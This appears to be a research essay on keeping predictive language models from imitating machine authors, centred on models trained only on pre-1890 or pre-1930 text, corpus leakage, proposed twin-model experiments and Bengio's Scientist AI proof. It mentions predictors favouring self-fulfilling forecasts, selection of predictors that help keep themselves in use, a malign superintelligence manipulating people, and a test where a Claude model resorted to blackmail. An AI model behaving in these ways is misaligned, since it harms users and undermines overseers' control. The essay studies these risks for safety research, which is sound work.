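An old-text model might be less dangerous if it correctly inferred what was writing its text than if it got the answer half right. A predictor whose data end in 1890 writes roughly what Victorians would write, so a model that recognised its text as a predictor's output could carry on in much the same way. A model that merely found the prose mechanical, and knew machines only from Butler and Shelley, might continue as a machine with plans of its own. The stories could then do harm that the clues alone would not, because they would give the suspected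 machine a character. Deleting the stories would remove that character, but the corpus would still contain the Devil, another character the model could adopt.

### A model that takes account of its own existence

Hubinger and colleagues think that a model able to reason about itself might update on its existence, size, design and type of training data. It might then assign more probability to histories that lead to its own creation, whatever the user conditions on. Limiting requests to the years between the cutoff and the model's construction would not fully prevent this, because the model's estimate of how long its construction took may be uncertain, and it could place itself in the predicted world too early.

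Whether the 1890 model infers a machine author depends largely on what year it takes the present to be. If it concludes that someone built it long after 1890, it has learned that advanced machines will exist one day, which is almost no evidence about who wrote a book in 1889. If it takes the last date in its corpus for the present, it has learned that a machine capable of writing the treatise exists in 1890, and the safeguard depends entirely on the model finding that nearly impossible.

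Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives a 1% chance that it was already running when the treatise appeared and, if so, a one-in-a-million chance that a machine like it wrote the book. The joint probability for an AI author then rises from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁸. For the excellent treatise in the earlier example, the posterior for an AI author rises from one in a million to about 1%. For the barely possible treatise, where a hoax also has a joint probability of 10⁻⁸, it rises from one in ten thousand to about one half.

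It isn't obvious how a model could learn from old books that it exists. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, a blog post, proposed building a predictor with no concept of "me" in its picture of the world. In the comments, the post's author described the belief such a system should lack as "I am a predictive world-model", probably running on hardware somewhere. A system with that belief could search its data for news of AI projects and start to work out which one it was. A critic replied that nobody knows how to build a predictor without the belief, or how to tell in advance whether a given system would have it.

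Another commenter thought it would be enough if no information about the system ever got back into its data, but doubted that anyone could arrange this. An old corpus comes unusually close to meeting this condition, because its authors all finished writing before anyone built the model and it contains no news of AI projects.

The corpus isn't perfectly clean, though. The same commenter had worked for an advertising company that removed customers' identities from its data to the legal standard, then found it could still narrow a record down to about three people. Scanning leaves similar clues in the text of old books. Scanning software can misread "the" as "tlie", an error a typesetter would rarely make, and a predictor has to learn such errors to predict the text.

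Across millions of pages, these errors are evidence that something recognized the letters by their shapes without understanding the text. The model may well treat them only as odd spellings. But they are better evidence of a real machine than any story about a golem, and they would remain in the corpus if such stories were deleted.

A model might also detect something about itself without help from its data. In an AXRP podcast interview (2025), Evans described research into whether language models can report on their internal states when the knowledge doesn't come solely from training. If they can, even removing every trace of AI from the corpus would not stop a model from learning about itself. The 1890 model would still have to describe what it found in the words Victorians used for human minds, so it might take itself for a person.

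### Predictions that bring themselves about

Self-knowledge is more worrying if the model also predicts that people will act on its output. Suppose depositors read its forecasts of a bank run. If the forecast is low, the real chance of a run is 10%, but if it is above one half, depositors panic and the real chance is 99%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, points out that many different reports may remain true once people have heard them, as both 10% and 99% do here.

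A predictor that picked whichever report made it more accurate would announce 99% and cause the run. Its expected log loss, a standard measure of forecast error, would be about 0.06 instead of 0.33. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this incentive to make the world predictable, because highly predictable worlds are not generally good, and dead people, for example, are easier to predict than living people.

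Training on historical text doesn't settle whether a model would consider the influence of its predictions. Hubinger and colleagues note that the model's predictions never influenced its training data, so training gives it no incentive either to consider that influence or to ignore it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* says that a predictor that ignored all its effects would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default.

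Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, are more hopeful. They argue that a predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers without choosing answers for their effects, as long as its developers train it on a fixed dataset and never reward it for what happens after they release a prediction. They also argue that serious harm would take coordinated errors across many questions, which training is unlikely to produce by accident.

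Their proof assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among the possible ones. This may be wrong, because a single habit, such as always looking for a self-fulfilling answer, could coordinate many errors. Pretraining on an 1890 corpus meets their condition about rewards, but it lacks another part of their design, which would record most statements as claims that somebody made. Bengio and colleagues list what this conversion must achieve but don't give a finished method.

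Selection could also restore the rewards. One commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* pointed out that if companies shut down some predictors and keep others, predictors whose forecasts happen to help keep them in use will become more common, even if no predictor knows that it exists.

The cutoff offers some protection here. If the 1890 model mistakenly treated its task as forecasting a bank run in 1891, the depositors its forecast could have frightened would already be dead. Its output could cause harm only if it also influenced modern readers. Hubinger and colleagues consider this possible if a model produces prophecies that are self-fulfilling in many different worlds.

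The cutoff doesn't prevent another form of self-reference, in which a model might suspect that its entire corpus comes from a simulation and that whoever runs the simulation can change what happens next. Hubinger and colleagues see no way to make this less probable by moving into the past. They would want the model to have a fixed, physical understanding of its camera, the process that collects its data. If the model treats the source of its data as an open question, it can imagine a deceiver behind the data without having read about computers, as Descartes did in 1641 when he described a deceiving demon.

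### What the word "automaton" adds

A good argument for deleting stories about automata is that a model trained on them would probably need fewer clues to infer a machine author than one trained without them. Similarly, GPT-3.5 could name Paris because it had already learned about the city.

Even if descriptions of artificial minds were deleted from the corpus, a capable model could still infer the idea of a machine author from passages about calculating engines and similar devices, which nobody would delete. A reader of *Macbeth* knows that a prophecy can help bring itself about. Deletion may also leave clues that a strong model can interpret, such as a letter mocking a book about machines that the corpus doesn't contain. Modern text that leaked into the corpus would supply the idea directly, and *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) concedes that its test of old-text models cannot rule out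 leakage.

The City 50337 experiment suggests a way to measure the difference. Researchers could take two 1890 models, one trained with the automata and one without, and fine-tune both on short testimonies about a correspondent called Mr Kay. He answers letters at any hour, never blots a page, and once replied to forty people in the same minute. The researchers would then ask each model what Mr Kay is. Suppose the model trained with the automata calls him an automaton after 500 testimonies. If the other model describes a writing machine after 5,000, deleting the automata only delayed the inference. If it never suggests anything more than a firm of clerks, the deletion worked for models of that ability.

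The effect of old stories about thinking machines would probably change as models improved. A weak model would fail to infer a machine author even with Butler's writing in its corpus, and a very strong one might do so without it. The stories would matter most for a model that can detect signs of a mechanical process in its texts but can't infer what produced them without a description of a thinking machine.

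## What models trained only on old text have shown

The 1890 model is imaginary, but developers have trained several models on old text alone. None is good enough to write a useful treatise on electricity, so they can't yet show whether the safeguard works. But they can show how much later text gets into an old corpus, and how modern AI systems influence a model when developers turn it into a chatbot.

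| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, English | end of 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, English | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, in several versions |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | English | 1900 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | London texts from 1800 on | 1875 |
| Lüshi-1840 | 983 million | 1.28 billion characters, classical Chinese | 1840 |
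| Wieszcz-XIX | up to 349 million | 6.7 billion tokens, Polish | 1918 |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 340 million | Victorian English | 1899 |

Levine and colleagues believe talkie is the largest old-text model. They chose 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright on works published by then has expired. They collected books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. They hoped to release a model on the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026. In mid-September their project page still listed it for "this summer", and there is no sign that it has come out.

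These models are weak by modern standards. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that talkie scored 56% on the easier part of a school science test, TypewriterLM 43% and GPT-1900 37%. Guessing would score about 25%. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model trained on modern text, scored 51% with an eighth of talkie's parameters.

Some of the weakness comes from poor transcription. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old pages reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on hand transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. They also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, which had the same design but learned from web text instead of old text. Talkie did worse than the twin on average, but about as well on language understanding and numeracy.

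One of their experiments is relevant to whether a model can work out things its corpus never described. They showed talkie a few programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked it to write new ones. It succeeded only with one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places, it produced the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus, which is a much smaller step than inferring, unaided, that a machine might write a book.

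A cutoff also doesn't give a model a precise sense of date. *Chronologic* (2026), a set of tests of how well models represent the past, found talkie only modestly good at writing in the style of a specified decade. Its writing tended to sound more modern than a typical nineteenth-century passage, probably because its corpus contains more text from later years. If a user gave talkie the title page from 1889, its answer might still draw partly on writing from the 1920s, the decade of *R.U.R.*

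### Later text in old corpora

Later text gets into an old corpus when a catalogue gives a document the wrong date, or when a modern editor adds an introduction or footnotes to an old book. Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove whole documents containing words or short phrases out of place before 1931, but it missed some. When a user asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie's answer named Franklin Roosevelt and listed three of his laws, two of them with the wrong year. The model can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

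The developers of TypewriterLM removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from their corpus, yet the model could still output the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. According to *A Language Model from 1913*, the probable source was a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. That series began in 1882, and the catalogue dated its later volumes to that year. An early version of the model also had information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789.

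Corpora in other languages are prone to their own mistakes. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a first attempt that dated Chinese books by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. The software mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the Liang dynasty of the sixth century, and so admitted his collected works to a corpus that was supposed to end in 1840. The corpus also lacked most of the text it should have included from the two centuries before the cutoff. Liu rebuilt it and then checked for late text using signs that the cleaning rules had not used. At least four whole books still appeared to date from after the cutoff, along with many modern notes and prefaces.

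To test whether a model respects its cutoff, the developers of TypewriterLM took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured how much each description surprised the model:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

A higher number means the model assigned the description a lower probability. TypewriterLM's average rose from 1.24 for events before its cutoff to 1.60 for events after it, and talkie's rose from 1.14 to 1.61. For a 100-byte description, TypewriterLM's increase is about 37 bits, which makes the description about 140 billion times less probable. A modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no such rise at 1913 or 1930.

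An average like this can show that most later text is missing, but it can't rule out a few leaked books. So the researchers also asked the models what they knew about 1,744 of the events. Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard required only the detail. The chat version of talkie passed the relaxed standard for 0.9% of later events, or about nine of 1,025, and TypewriterLM passed it for at most 0.6%. No model passed the strict standard for more than one later event.

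These results offer limited reassurance, because the models also fail to reproduce most of what was in their training text. Talkie's chat version met the strict standard for only 34.5% of events before its cutoff, and TypewriterLM's best version for 6.2%. A model that can't reproduce most of the history in its corpus will seldom reproduce a stray fact from a leaked footnote. Chance also affects the results. Talkie correctly dated the New Deal to 1933 in an earlier run, but in the final run it met the strict standard for no event after its cutoff. And since the questions are about historical events, they could easily miss a leaked essay on computers.

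### How much leakage would it take?

If one token in 100,000 of talkie's corpus were leaked text, the leak would total 2.6 million tokens, about as much as 26 novels the length of *Frankenstein*. Butler's three chapters on machines in *Erewhon* run to about 15,000 tokens, on a rough estimate, so the leaked text would be more than 170 times as long. Even if the corpus held forty copies of the novel, the chapters would add up to only 600,000 tokens.

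The real rate could be much higher. Kocur (2026) measured how much later text remained in the part of *Wieszcz-XIX*'s Polish corpus that came from a library of transcribed literature. This later text made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the whole corpus's bytes, or 40 to 380 times the rate in the example. The same share of talkie's corpus would be roughly 100 million to a billion tokens. Catalogue dates did not help much. Kocur found 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions, none of which the date field had flagged.

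But hardly any of this text is about AI. Much of the Polish residue consists of later translations, including eleven volumes of Proust. If one leaked token in a thousand dealt with computers or thinking machines, the 2.6 million tokens in the first example would include only 2,600 such tokens, fewer than in one copy of Butler's chapters. At the lower Polish rate there would be about 100,000, or seven times the length of the chapters. So it isn't clear which source would be larger.

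The kind of text matters more than the amount. A model could learn from Butler that machines might one day surpass people, but no book from before 1890 truthfully describes a machine that writes essays and answers questions. If a model trained on old text knows of such a machine in any detail, it more likely learned this from later text that leaked into its training data.

The two sources may also appear in the same book. A modern editor introducing *Erewhon* or *Frankenstein* has good reason to mention computers, and such introductions are one way later text gets past a filter. Books about artificial minds are therefore among the most important to check for modern additions.

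The developers of talkie and TypewriterLM have so far reported leaks about politics and war, but none about AI. David Duvenaud, one of talkie's developers, said that talkie has no idea what a large language model is, according to *Вінтажний чат-бот*, a report on the Ukrainian technology site Highload. The report doesn't explain how he checked.

### When an AI writes part of the corpus

Transcribing scanned pages can add a few words written by an AI to an old corpus, even if nothing in the corpus is about AI. Levine and colleagues found that the newest transcription software, which uses AI models that process both images and text, is more accurate than the older kind but sometimes inserts modern facts.

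Because old text is scarce, *Vintage Large Language Models* suggests using another language model to paraphrase and rearrange old documents until there are enough of them. That model could introduce modern knowledge. To prevent this, developers could first train a weak model on clean text from before 1900, then use it to write additional training text for a better one.

Training a better model on period-style text written by a weak one would solve the problem of leaked facts, but a machine would then have written a large share of the corpus. That text is probably harmless, since the weak model only imitates Victorians. But anyone who relies on an old corpus because no machine wrote any of it would lose that assurance. If the better model learned to tell the machine-written pages from the human ones, its prior for a machine author could rise sharply.

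### How post-training brings modern AI back

Anthropic's Claude models played a large part in training talkie's chat version. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie on questions and answers made from period etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. They then gave it tasks such as summarising a document, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and trained it to produce the kind of answer Claude preferred more often. Claude's average rating of talkie's ability to follow instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

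The developers concede that using a modern AI system as a judge inevitably makes talkie behave anachronistically. After the second stage of training, a smaller version wrote in numbered lists like those in web articles. A judge can pass on such habits without mentioning AI. Nothing in the developers' account suggests that they told talkie it was a machine, but the way it answers now partly reflects what a modern AI system prefers. This influence is a greater concern for the authorship claim than the Turk is. The developers hope eventually to use old-text models as judges instead.

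Post-training also raised the share of events before the cutoff for which talkie met the strict standard, from 2.9% to 34.5%. The share of later events for which it passed the relaxed standard rose from 0.3% to 0.9%. The chat version may be better at answering questions, and so at reproducing later knowledge that had already leaked into the corpus, or some later knowledge may have come from Claude. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

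The developers of TypewriterLM tried to exclude modern influence more strictly. They accepted an answer for training only if every word in it came from its pre-1913 source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, which people then reviewed. The developers then trained their own old-text model to write questions, and used an AI judge to choose 287,860 of the resulting question-and-answer pairs. In *A Language Model from 1913*, answers from the version trained on the first thousand examples won 46.5% of comparisons against GPT-1900, whose developer had trained it on answers that a modern model wrote freely. So keeping modern AI out of the answers reduced their quality rather little, at least compared with a model as modest as GPT-1900.

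Restricting vocabulary can't exclude every modern idea. "I am an engine which answers all who write to me" uses only words a Victorian would know. But the answers came from old documents, so a sentence like that could be an answer only if it appeared in one of them.

### How the models describe themselves

One user asked talkie to describe itself in human terms. It answered, "I am a man of mixed European and American parentage", and said that it was born in Virginia in 1856, studied at Princeton, trained in law and never married. This is weak evidence that the model takes itself for a person, because the user had asked for human terms. The answer also reads like an entry in a biographical dictionary, and the birthplace, birth year and university match Woodrow Wilson's. Talkie may have been imitating how the encyclopedias in its training data describe people.

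In another chat, talkie wrote about 1950 as though it were writing in 1846. Asked about computers in the future, it described an office job with hours from ten to six. These are single conversations that users chose to share, so they are weak evidence of how often talkie gives such answers. Still, a man born in 1856 could not have been writing in 1846, and the two answers suggest that talkie does not keep a consistent speaker or date.

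The developers also think these models cannot identify their own cutoff dates. According to Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data Speaks Like the Most Old-Timey*, Duvenaud wrote that talkie gets no standing instructions describing its situation, and that models like it are "not smart enough yet" to work out their cutoff date by introspection. Liu also assumes that a model with no post-training cannot report its own cutoff. Today's old-text models therefore do not pose the danger that a predictor will reason about its own existence. Duvenaud's "yet" is fair, since nobody has tested this on an old-text model nearly as capable as current systems.

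Better interviews wouldn't solve the problem either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared modern models' descriptions of their own behaviour with their actual behaviour in nine evaluations, and found that the descriptions were mostly of AI assistants in general. Larger models' descriptions were no more accurate. A model trained only on old text has no AI assistants to generalise from, so it might instead describe a generic gentleman of letters. If talkie's answer is that it is a bachelor from Virginia, that may reflect only how Americans wrote about themselves, not how talkie will behave.

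One reader of a discussion about talkie raised a different worry, arguing that post-training teaches a predictor to obey and that old books are full of servants and slaves who resist their masters. On this view, a predictor trained on Victorian text would associate an obedient speaker with a servant rather than an automaton. Another reader doubted that talkie would describe itself as a slave. A third wanted to see how talkie would behave in the test where a Claude model resorted to blackmail.

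Nobody seems to have run that test, or any other test of misalignment, on an old-text model. There also appear to be no published studies of how such models attribute texts to authors, and no systematic studies of how they describe themselves. Researchers have instead measured knowledge, style, leakage and general ability.

### A feasible experiment

Researchers could fill much of this gap by training pairs of models whose training texts differ only in their passages about artificial beings. Tice and colleagues did something similar with modern text about AI, and Liu has shown that the method works for historical sources. He trained three models of 294 million parameters on Chinese corpora with different coverage. Adding court records that began in the 1820s made later events less surprising, and the models' results diverged from that decade onwards. Passages about automata make up a tiny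 share of any Victorian corpus, so their effect would be harder to detect than that of the court records, which were a large addition.

The test could use TypewriterLM's corpus, which its developers have released, cut off at 1890. Talkie's corpus isn't an option for outsiders: in May 2026, talkie's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offered three models and no datasets. Four versions of the corpus would be useful:

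- the full corpus, with its stories about automata
- the same corpus with every such passage replaced by other text from the same decade
- one in which the passages appear a hundred times as often
- the full corpus plus half a million tokens of modern journalism about chatbots, or roughly one token in 100,000

The third version includes a hundred times the usual amount of text about automata, in case the usual amount has an effect too small to detect. If even that changed nothing, the usual amount would be very unlikely to matter. The fourth would show whether a small leak has a larger effect than the old stories.

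Small models are cheap to train. Kocur trained his for about $104, and Constantin (2026), in *Making a vintage LLM from scratch*, spent about $80 on a model with 340 million parameters and a cutoff of 1900. Training five models for each version of the corpus, to measure how much results vary by chance, would cost around $2,000. Models this small would mostly be useful for finding faults in the method, since Mr. Chatterbox, which is equally small, recalled only one of 492 historical events. By a common rule of thumb, training a model like TypewriterLM takes about 6 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, or some 4,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Renting the chip for that long would cost very roughly $10,000 per model.

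Each model would read passages of rising quality and predict who wrote them. The passages must be new to the model, because it might recognise a famous page of Maxwell's. They must also be written by people, since a modern AI's writing could contain real signs of a machine author. The style should stay the same while the physics advances from a school lesson to results that nobody had in 1890. Current old-text models may not be able to tell good physics from bad, so a sensible first test would use arithmetic, where talkie does about as well as its modern twin. The easiest page would hold a few short sums, and the hardest a hundred enormous ones, all correct.

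The researchers would follow each passage with a closing line such as "The foregoing is the work of" and one of four endings, which name a gentleman, a departed spirit, a hoaxer or an engine with no human hand to guide it. They would compute the probability the model gives to each ending, in bits, rather than ask it to choose, and would use several wordings for each kind of author. Every wording should use words that are common in all versions of the corpus, because a model that had never seen the word "automaton" would, for that reason alone, give a low probability to an ending that used it.

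The table uses invented numbers to show how a result might look for one model. Each additional bit halves the probability, and the percentages give each author's share of the four authors' total.

| Author named in the ending | Ordinary passage | Extraordinary passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gentleman | 10 bits, 99.5% | 16 bits, 61.5% |
| Hoaxer | 18 bits, 0.4% | 17 bits, 30.8% |
| Spirit | 20 bits, 0.1% | 19 bits, 7.7% |
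| Engine | 30 bits, about one in a million | 27 bits, 0.03% |

In this example, the better passage makes a machine author about 300 times as likely, but still very unlikely. Nearly all the probability that the gentleman loses as a candidate author goes to hoaxers and spirits.

The comparison between twins would depend on how these numbers change with the quality of the passage. If the model without automata needed 34 bits for the engine after the ordinary passage and 31 after the extraordinary one, the stories would have made a machine author sixteen times as likely at every level of quality, without making the model treat brilliance as stronger evidence of a machine. If the model without automata instead needed 30 bits after both passages, the stories would have taught the other twin to treat brilliance as evidence of a machine, and the gap between the twins would probably widen as users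 asked for better work.

These figures would measure only who the model infers the author to be. To test whether that inference does any harm, the researchers would also have each model continue the passages, and have physicists who didn't know which model wrote each continuation look for errors that could mislead a reader. If the model whose training text included automata made more errors, that would support the knowledge claim only if the model still identified the author as a gentleman.

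A negative result would mean little unless the method can detect when a model suspects a machine author. Talkie's modern twin could test this. It learned from web pages that discuss AI, probably including some that AI systems wrote, so after a typical chatbot's essay it should favour a closing line, suitably reworded, that indicates a machine author. If it didn't, the closing line would be a poor measure, and researchers might need to probe the model's internal states instead.

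To study how the models describe themselves, researchers could adapt a marking scheme from *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). The scheme tests whether a modern model has taken on a nineteenth-century persona, partly by checking whether the model gives a date in the 1800s as its own present. An adapted version would also record whether the speaker claims to be a person, a spirit or a machine. Researchers could put several hundred neutral questions, such as "Where do you live?", to chat versions of all the twins. The answers would show whether the bachelor from Virginia is typical and whether the stories about automata affect which persona answers.

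## Controlling who is predicted instead of what is known

If the authorship claim is right, developers don't have to keep AI out of a predictor's training data. They could train it on everything people have written about machines, as long as it kept predicting people. This would help a lot in practice, because a model trained on recent text can draw on more than a century of physics that the 1890 model lacks.

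To control who is predicted, Hubinger and colleagues suggest removing AI-written text from the training data and labelling every document with its true date and source. Bengio and colleagues propose a more radical change, a predictor that would estimate whether statements are true instead of continuing anybody's text.

### Removing what AI systems wrote

Removing AI-written text from the training data resembles a historical cutoff, except that developers can keep newer text if they know a person wrote it. The model would learn from news reports, novels and research papers that AI systems exist, but it would never be trained on text written by one. It might therefore learn to assume that the text it predicts is never written by an AI. Similarly, someone who has read only parliamentary debates knows that the country has children but doesn't expect a child to give the next speech.

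Hubinger and colleagues point out that a single AI text in the training data would contradict the rule "never predict an AI". The model might then learn that such texts are rare, and the safeguard would depend on how rare they are. In the earlier invented example, a modern model gave an AI author of the excellent treatise a joint probability of 10⁻³ and a human author 10⁻⁶. If a filter lets through one AI text in a thousand and the model learns that rate, the joint probability for an AI author also falls to 10⁻⁶, and the posterior probability of an AI author is one half. Lowering that posterior to 0.1% would require a filter that misses only one AI text in a million.

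The average rate probably makes a filter look better than it is, because software that judges text by style will have the most trouble with the best machine writing, which is what the user wants to imitate. If one in ten excellent machine-written treatises got through the filter, the posterior probability of an AI author would still be 99%. Even the 91% accuracy that Desai and colleagues found for the best models is far from one miss in a million.

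A model might learn the wrong rule even from very well filtered text. If a filter removes everything that reads like machine writing, the remaining text fits both "AI systems never write here" and "AI systems write here only when they can pass for people". A model that learned the second rule would continue the treatise as a machine passing for a person would. Hubinger and colleagues say that nobody understands how models generalise the details of data collection, so developers have no reliable way to choose which rule a model learns.

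Developers could instead keep only documents whose human origin they can trace, such as books printed before language models existed. This would be more reliable, but it would amount to a historical cutoff for most of the web. A strict rule would also exclude synthetic training text, including the documents about well-behaved AI that worked well for Tice and colleagues, so people would have to write those documents instead.

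Perhaps the most serious objection, according to Hubinger and colleagues, is that a malign superintelligence could manipulate people into writing what it wants. Every page would still have a human author, so even a perfect filter against AI-written text would keep it.

This objection is very weak for the 1890 model. A machine that worked through a Victorian physicist would still have to exist in 1889, and the model assigns that an extremely low probability. Even then, the machine would have needed a human helper to get the book printed under a man's name.

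The relevant date is when the camera stopped recording, not the one on the title page. If a modern model continues the same page from 1889, its camera has recorded text from the 2020s, when a machine could have persuaded a living person to forge a Victorian treatise. Old books contain their own version of the objection, in the spirits and devils that supposedly wrote through human hands, and removing AI-written text would not address those.

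### Labelling text with its date and source

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest marking each training document with its date and web address. A user could then request an article from a particular journal and date, which should make the model less likely to treat the request as a parody or a test prompt. They did not test these tags.

Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested inserting the tags at random points in each document, with the date and address in random order. A user could then open a tag anywhere in a text and see which date and source the model predicted. This might reveal a change of author partway through a long treatise. If the text began with a tag for London in 1889, but by page fifty the model predicted the address of a chatbot site, the user could stop reading.

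Developers could label each training document as written by a person or a machine. A user could then put the "human" label on a prompt, which would give the model strong evidence that a human wrote the text, though the label could be wrong. If developers had mislabelled one machine text in ten thousand as human, the label would cut the odds of an AI author by a factor of about ten thousand. For the modern model and the excellent treatise, the odds would fall from 1,000 to 1 in favour of an AI to 1 to 10, a posterior probability of about 9%. Labelling therefore depends on identifying AI text accurately, as filtering does, but it lets developers keep that text for training.

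Hubinger and colleagues advise developers to commit, as visibly as possible, to using only genuine labels in training. Users could still put a false label on a prompt, because the model should have learned how developers labelled its training data, not how people write prompts. The false label could fail if the model learned instead to predict any text that resembles its training data.

Labels in an old corpus can also be wrong by accident. One catalogue assigned later volumes of *Mineral Resources of the United States* to 1882. A model trained with those dates would learn that a document dated 1882 can describe events in 1918. It could then reasonably assign some probability to a treatise dated 1889 coming from a later period, when machines might write. Developers would do better to label such a volume "1882 or later" than to copy the catalogue's date.

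Even accurate labels can remove some protection. A label that places the treatise in a respected journal makes a hoax less likely, and for a barely possible treatise, the chance of a hoax had kept the posterior probability of an AI author low. Labels are therefore safest when the user asks for something that people of the time could have written.

### A predictor that treats writing as evidence

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system called Scientist AI in 2025 and published a formal argument for the safety of its predictor in 2026. The predictor would learn to give well-calibrated probabilities that statements are true, according to *The Case for Scientist AI* by LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares the system to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

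Before training, software would convert every source into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records what a source claimed and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Bengio and colleagues would record only that the society made this claim. The claim itself would be a separate statement, and the predictor should give it a probability close to zero.

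Bengio and colleagues add a component called the Explainer so that the predictor evaluates claims instead of merely collecting them. The Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might account for a record. Whenever a source claims something, one of the proposed explanations must be that the claim is true. If fifty observers report a comet, a real comet explains all fifty reports, whereas fifty separate lies or mistakes each need a cause. The researchers therefore expect factual explanations to prevail over others, but they present this as an assumption to test.

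The user would ask the predictor whether an equation in the treatise is true, not what the author would write next. Suppose the predictor gives the equation a 1% chance of being true before processing the book. If the author is an honest physicist who would be fifty times as likely to print the equation if it were true than if it were false, its appearance in the book raises the probability to about 34%. If the author is a machine that would print it either way to mislead readers, the probability stays at 1%. The predictor can therefore recognize a hostile author and use that only to discount the text, whereas an ordinary predictor would start writing as that author.

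This protection depends on what the user asks. Bengio and colleagues argue that a user could recover ordinary next-word predictions from their system by asking how likely a text is to continue with each possible word. Anyone who did this with the treatise would make the system imitate its author again, and would get a hostile machine's words if the predictor assigned a high probability to such a machine having written the treatise.

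A predictor that only judges statements also can't write the treatise. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a generator that produces ideas and a neutral estimator that checks them. The generator could draft the treatise while the predictor, acting as the estimator, gave the probability that each equation was correct. If the generator were an ordinary language model, it might still write as if a machine were the author, so the user's safety would depend on whether the predictor caught its errors.

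### What the safety proof covers

The proof concerns predictors that would be dangerous even behind a guardrail, a check that withholds any answer the predictor estimates to be too risky. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it in this way would still raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. They prove that:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

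To define R, the researchers group untrained predictors by their score on the training objective and take the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. With invented values of 10⁻¹² for R and 1,000 for C, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. The researchers concede that neither R nor C can be computed directly in practice, and that the proof is simple algebra once one accepts that C is limited.

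The case for safety therefore rests mainly on reasons to expect both quantities to be small. R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one of their examples, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversational turns for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it.

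C should be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Training might still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they shared some property with accurate ones. The researchers also assume that the predictor understands the statements it judges and approaches the right probabilities with enough training. They require that nobody has chosen the data to produce a harmful result.

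The theorem doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes or larger systems that use the predictor to act, so LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a formal case based on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee.

For a predictor trained on old text, the choice of standard for measuring errors matters most. Bengio and colleagues measure errors against the probabilities that ideal reasoning would reach from the system's prior and data. Their argument covers a predictor that gives a hidden malicious agent a higher probability than this standard does. But if the prior and data made such an agent likely, predicting one would not be an error.

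The Scientist AI design seems better suited to modern data, with plenty of direct measurements, than to a Victorian corpus that ends in 1890. An ordinary predictor only needs to model what people write about devils, but the Scientist AI predictor would have to consider whether a devil had actually dictated a page each time someone claimed that one had. The corpus would contain many sincere reports that spirits exist, and even a printed table of measurements would normally count as someone's claim. Developers could add proofs and computations without revealing later history, but these would provide little evidence about whether spirits exist.

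Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that making an AI honest requires changing only the training objective and the way developers process the data. Both changes are large, and nobody has published a finished method for the conversion. Bengio and colleagues would train the predictor from scratch instead of starting from an existing language model. They argue that the same kind of network, data and computing power should suffice, but have not verified this in experiments. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and fear it would arrive too late to matter.

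### Comparing the safeguards

An artificial mind could affect a predictor's output in three ways: the predictor could infer that a text's author is an AI, generate the words of an artificial character, or infer that it is itself a machine. Nobody has compared these safeguards experimentally, so the table's entries are inferences from how each safeguard would work.

| Safeguard | AI author inferred | Artificial character | Self-inference | Cost in data | Cost in usefulness |
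|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical cutoff | very unlikely for modest requests dated before the cutoff | little protection after post-training | harder, because old text doesn't describe AI | loses all later text | no later knowledge |
| Deleting automata from an old corpus | slightly less likely | removes some ready-made roles | may delay it | very small | very small |
| Removing AI-written text | much less likely if the filter is nearly perfect | no protection, because people also write robots' lines | little protection | loses AI text and any human text removed by mistake | limited to what people could write |
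| Date and source labels | less likely if labels are accurate | can mark a speech as fiction | little protection | none lost, but every document needs a label | may improve control |
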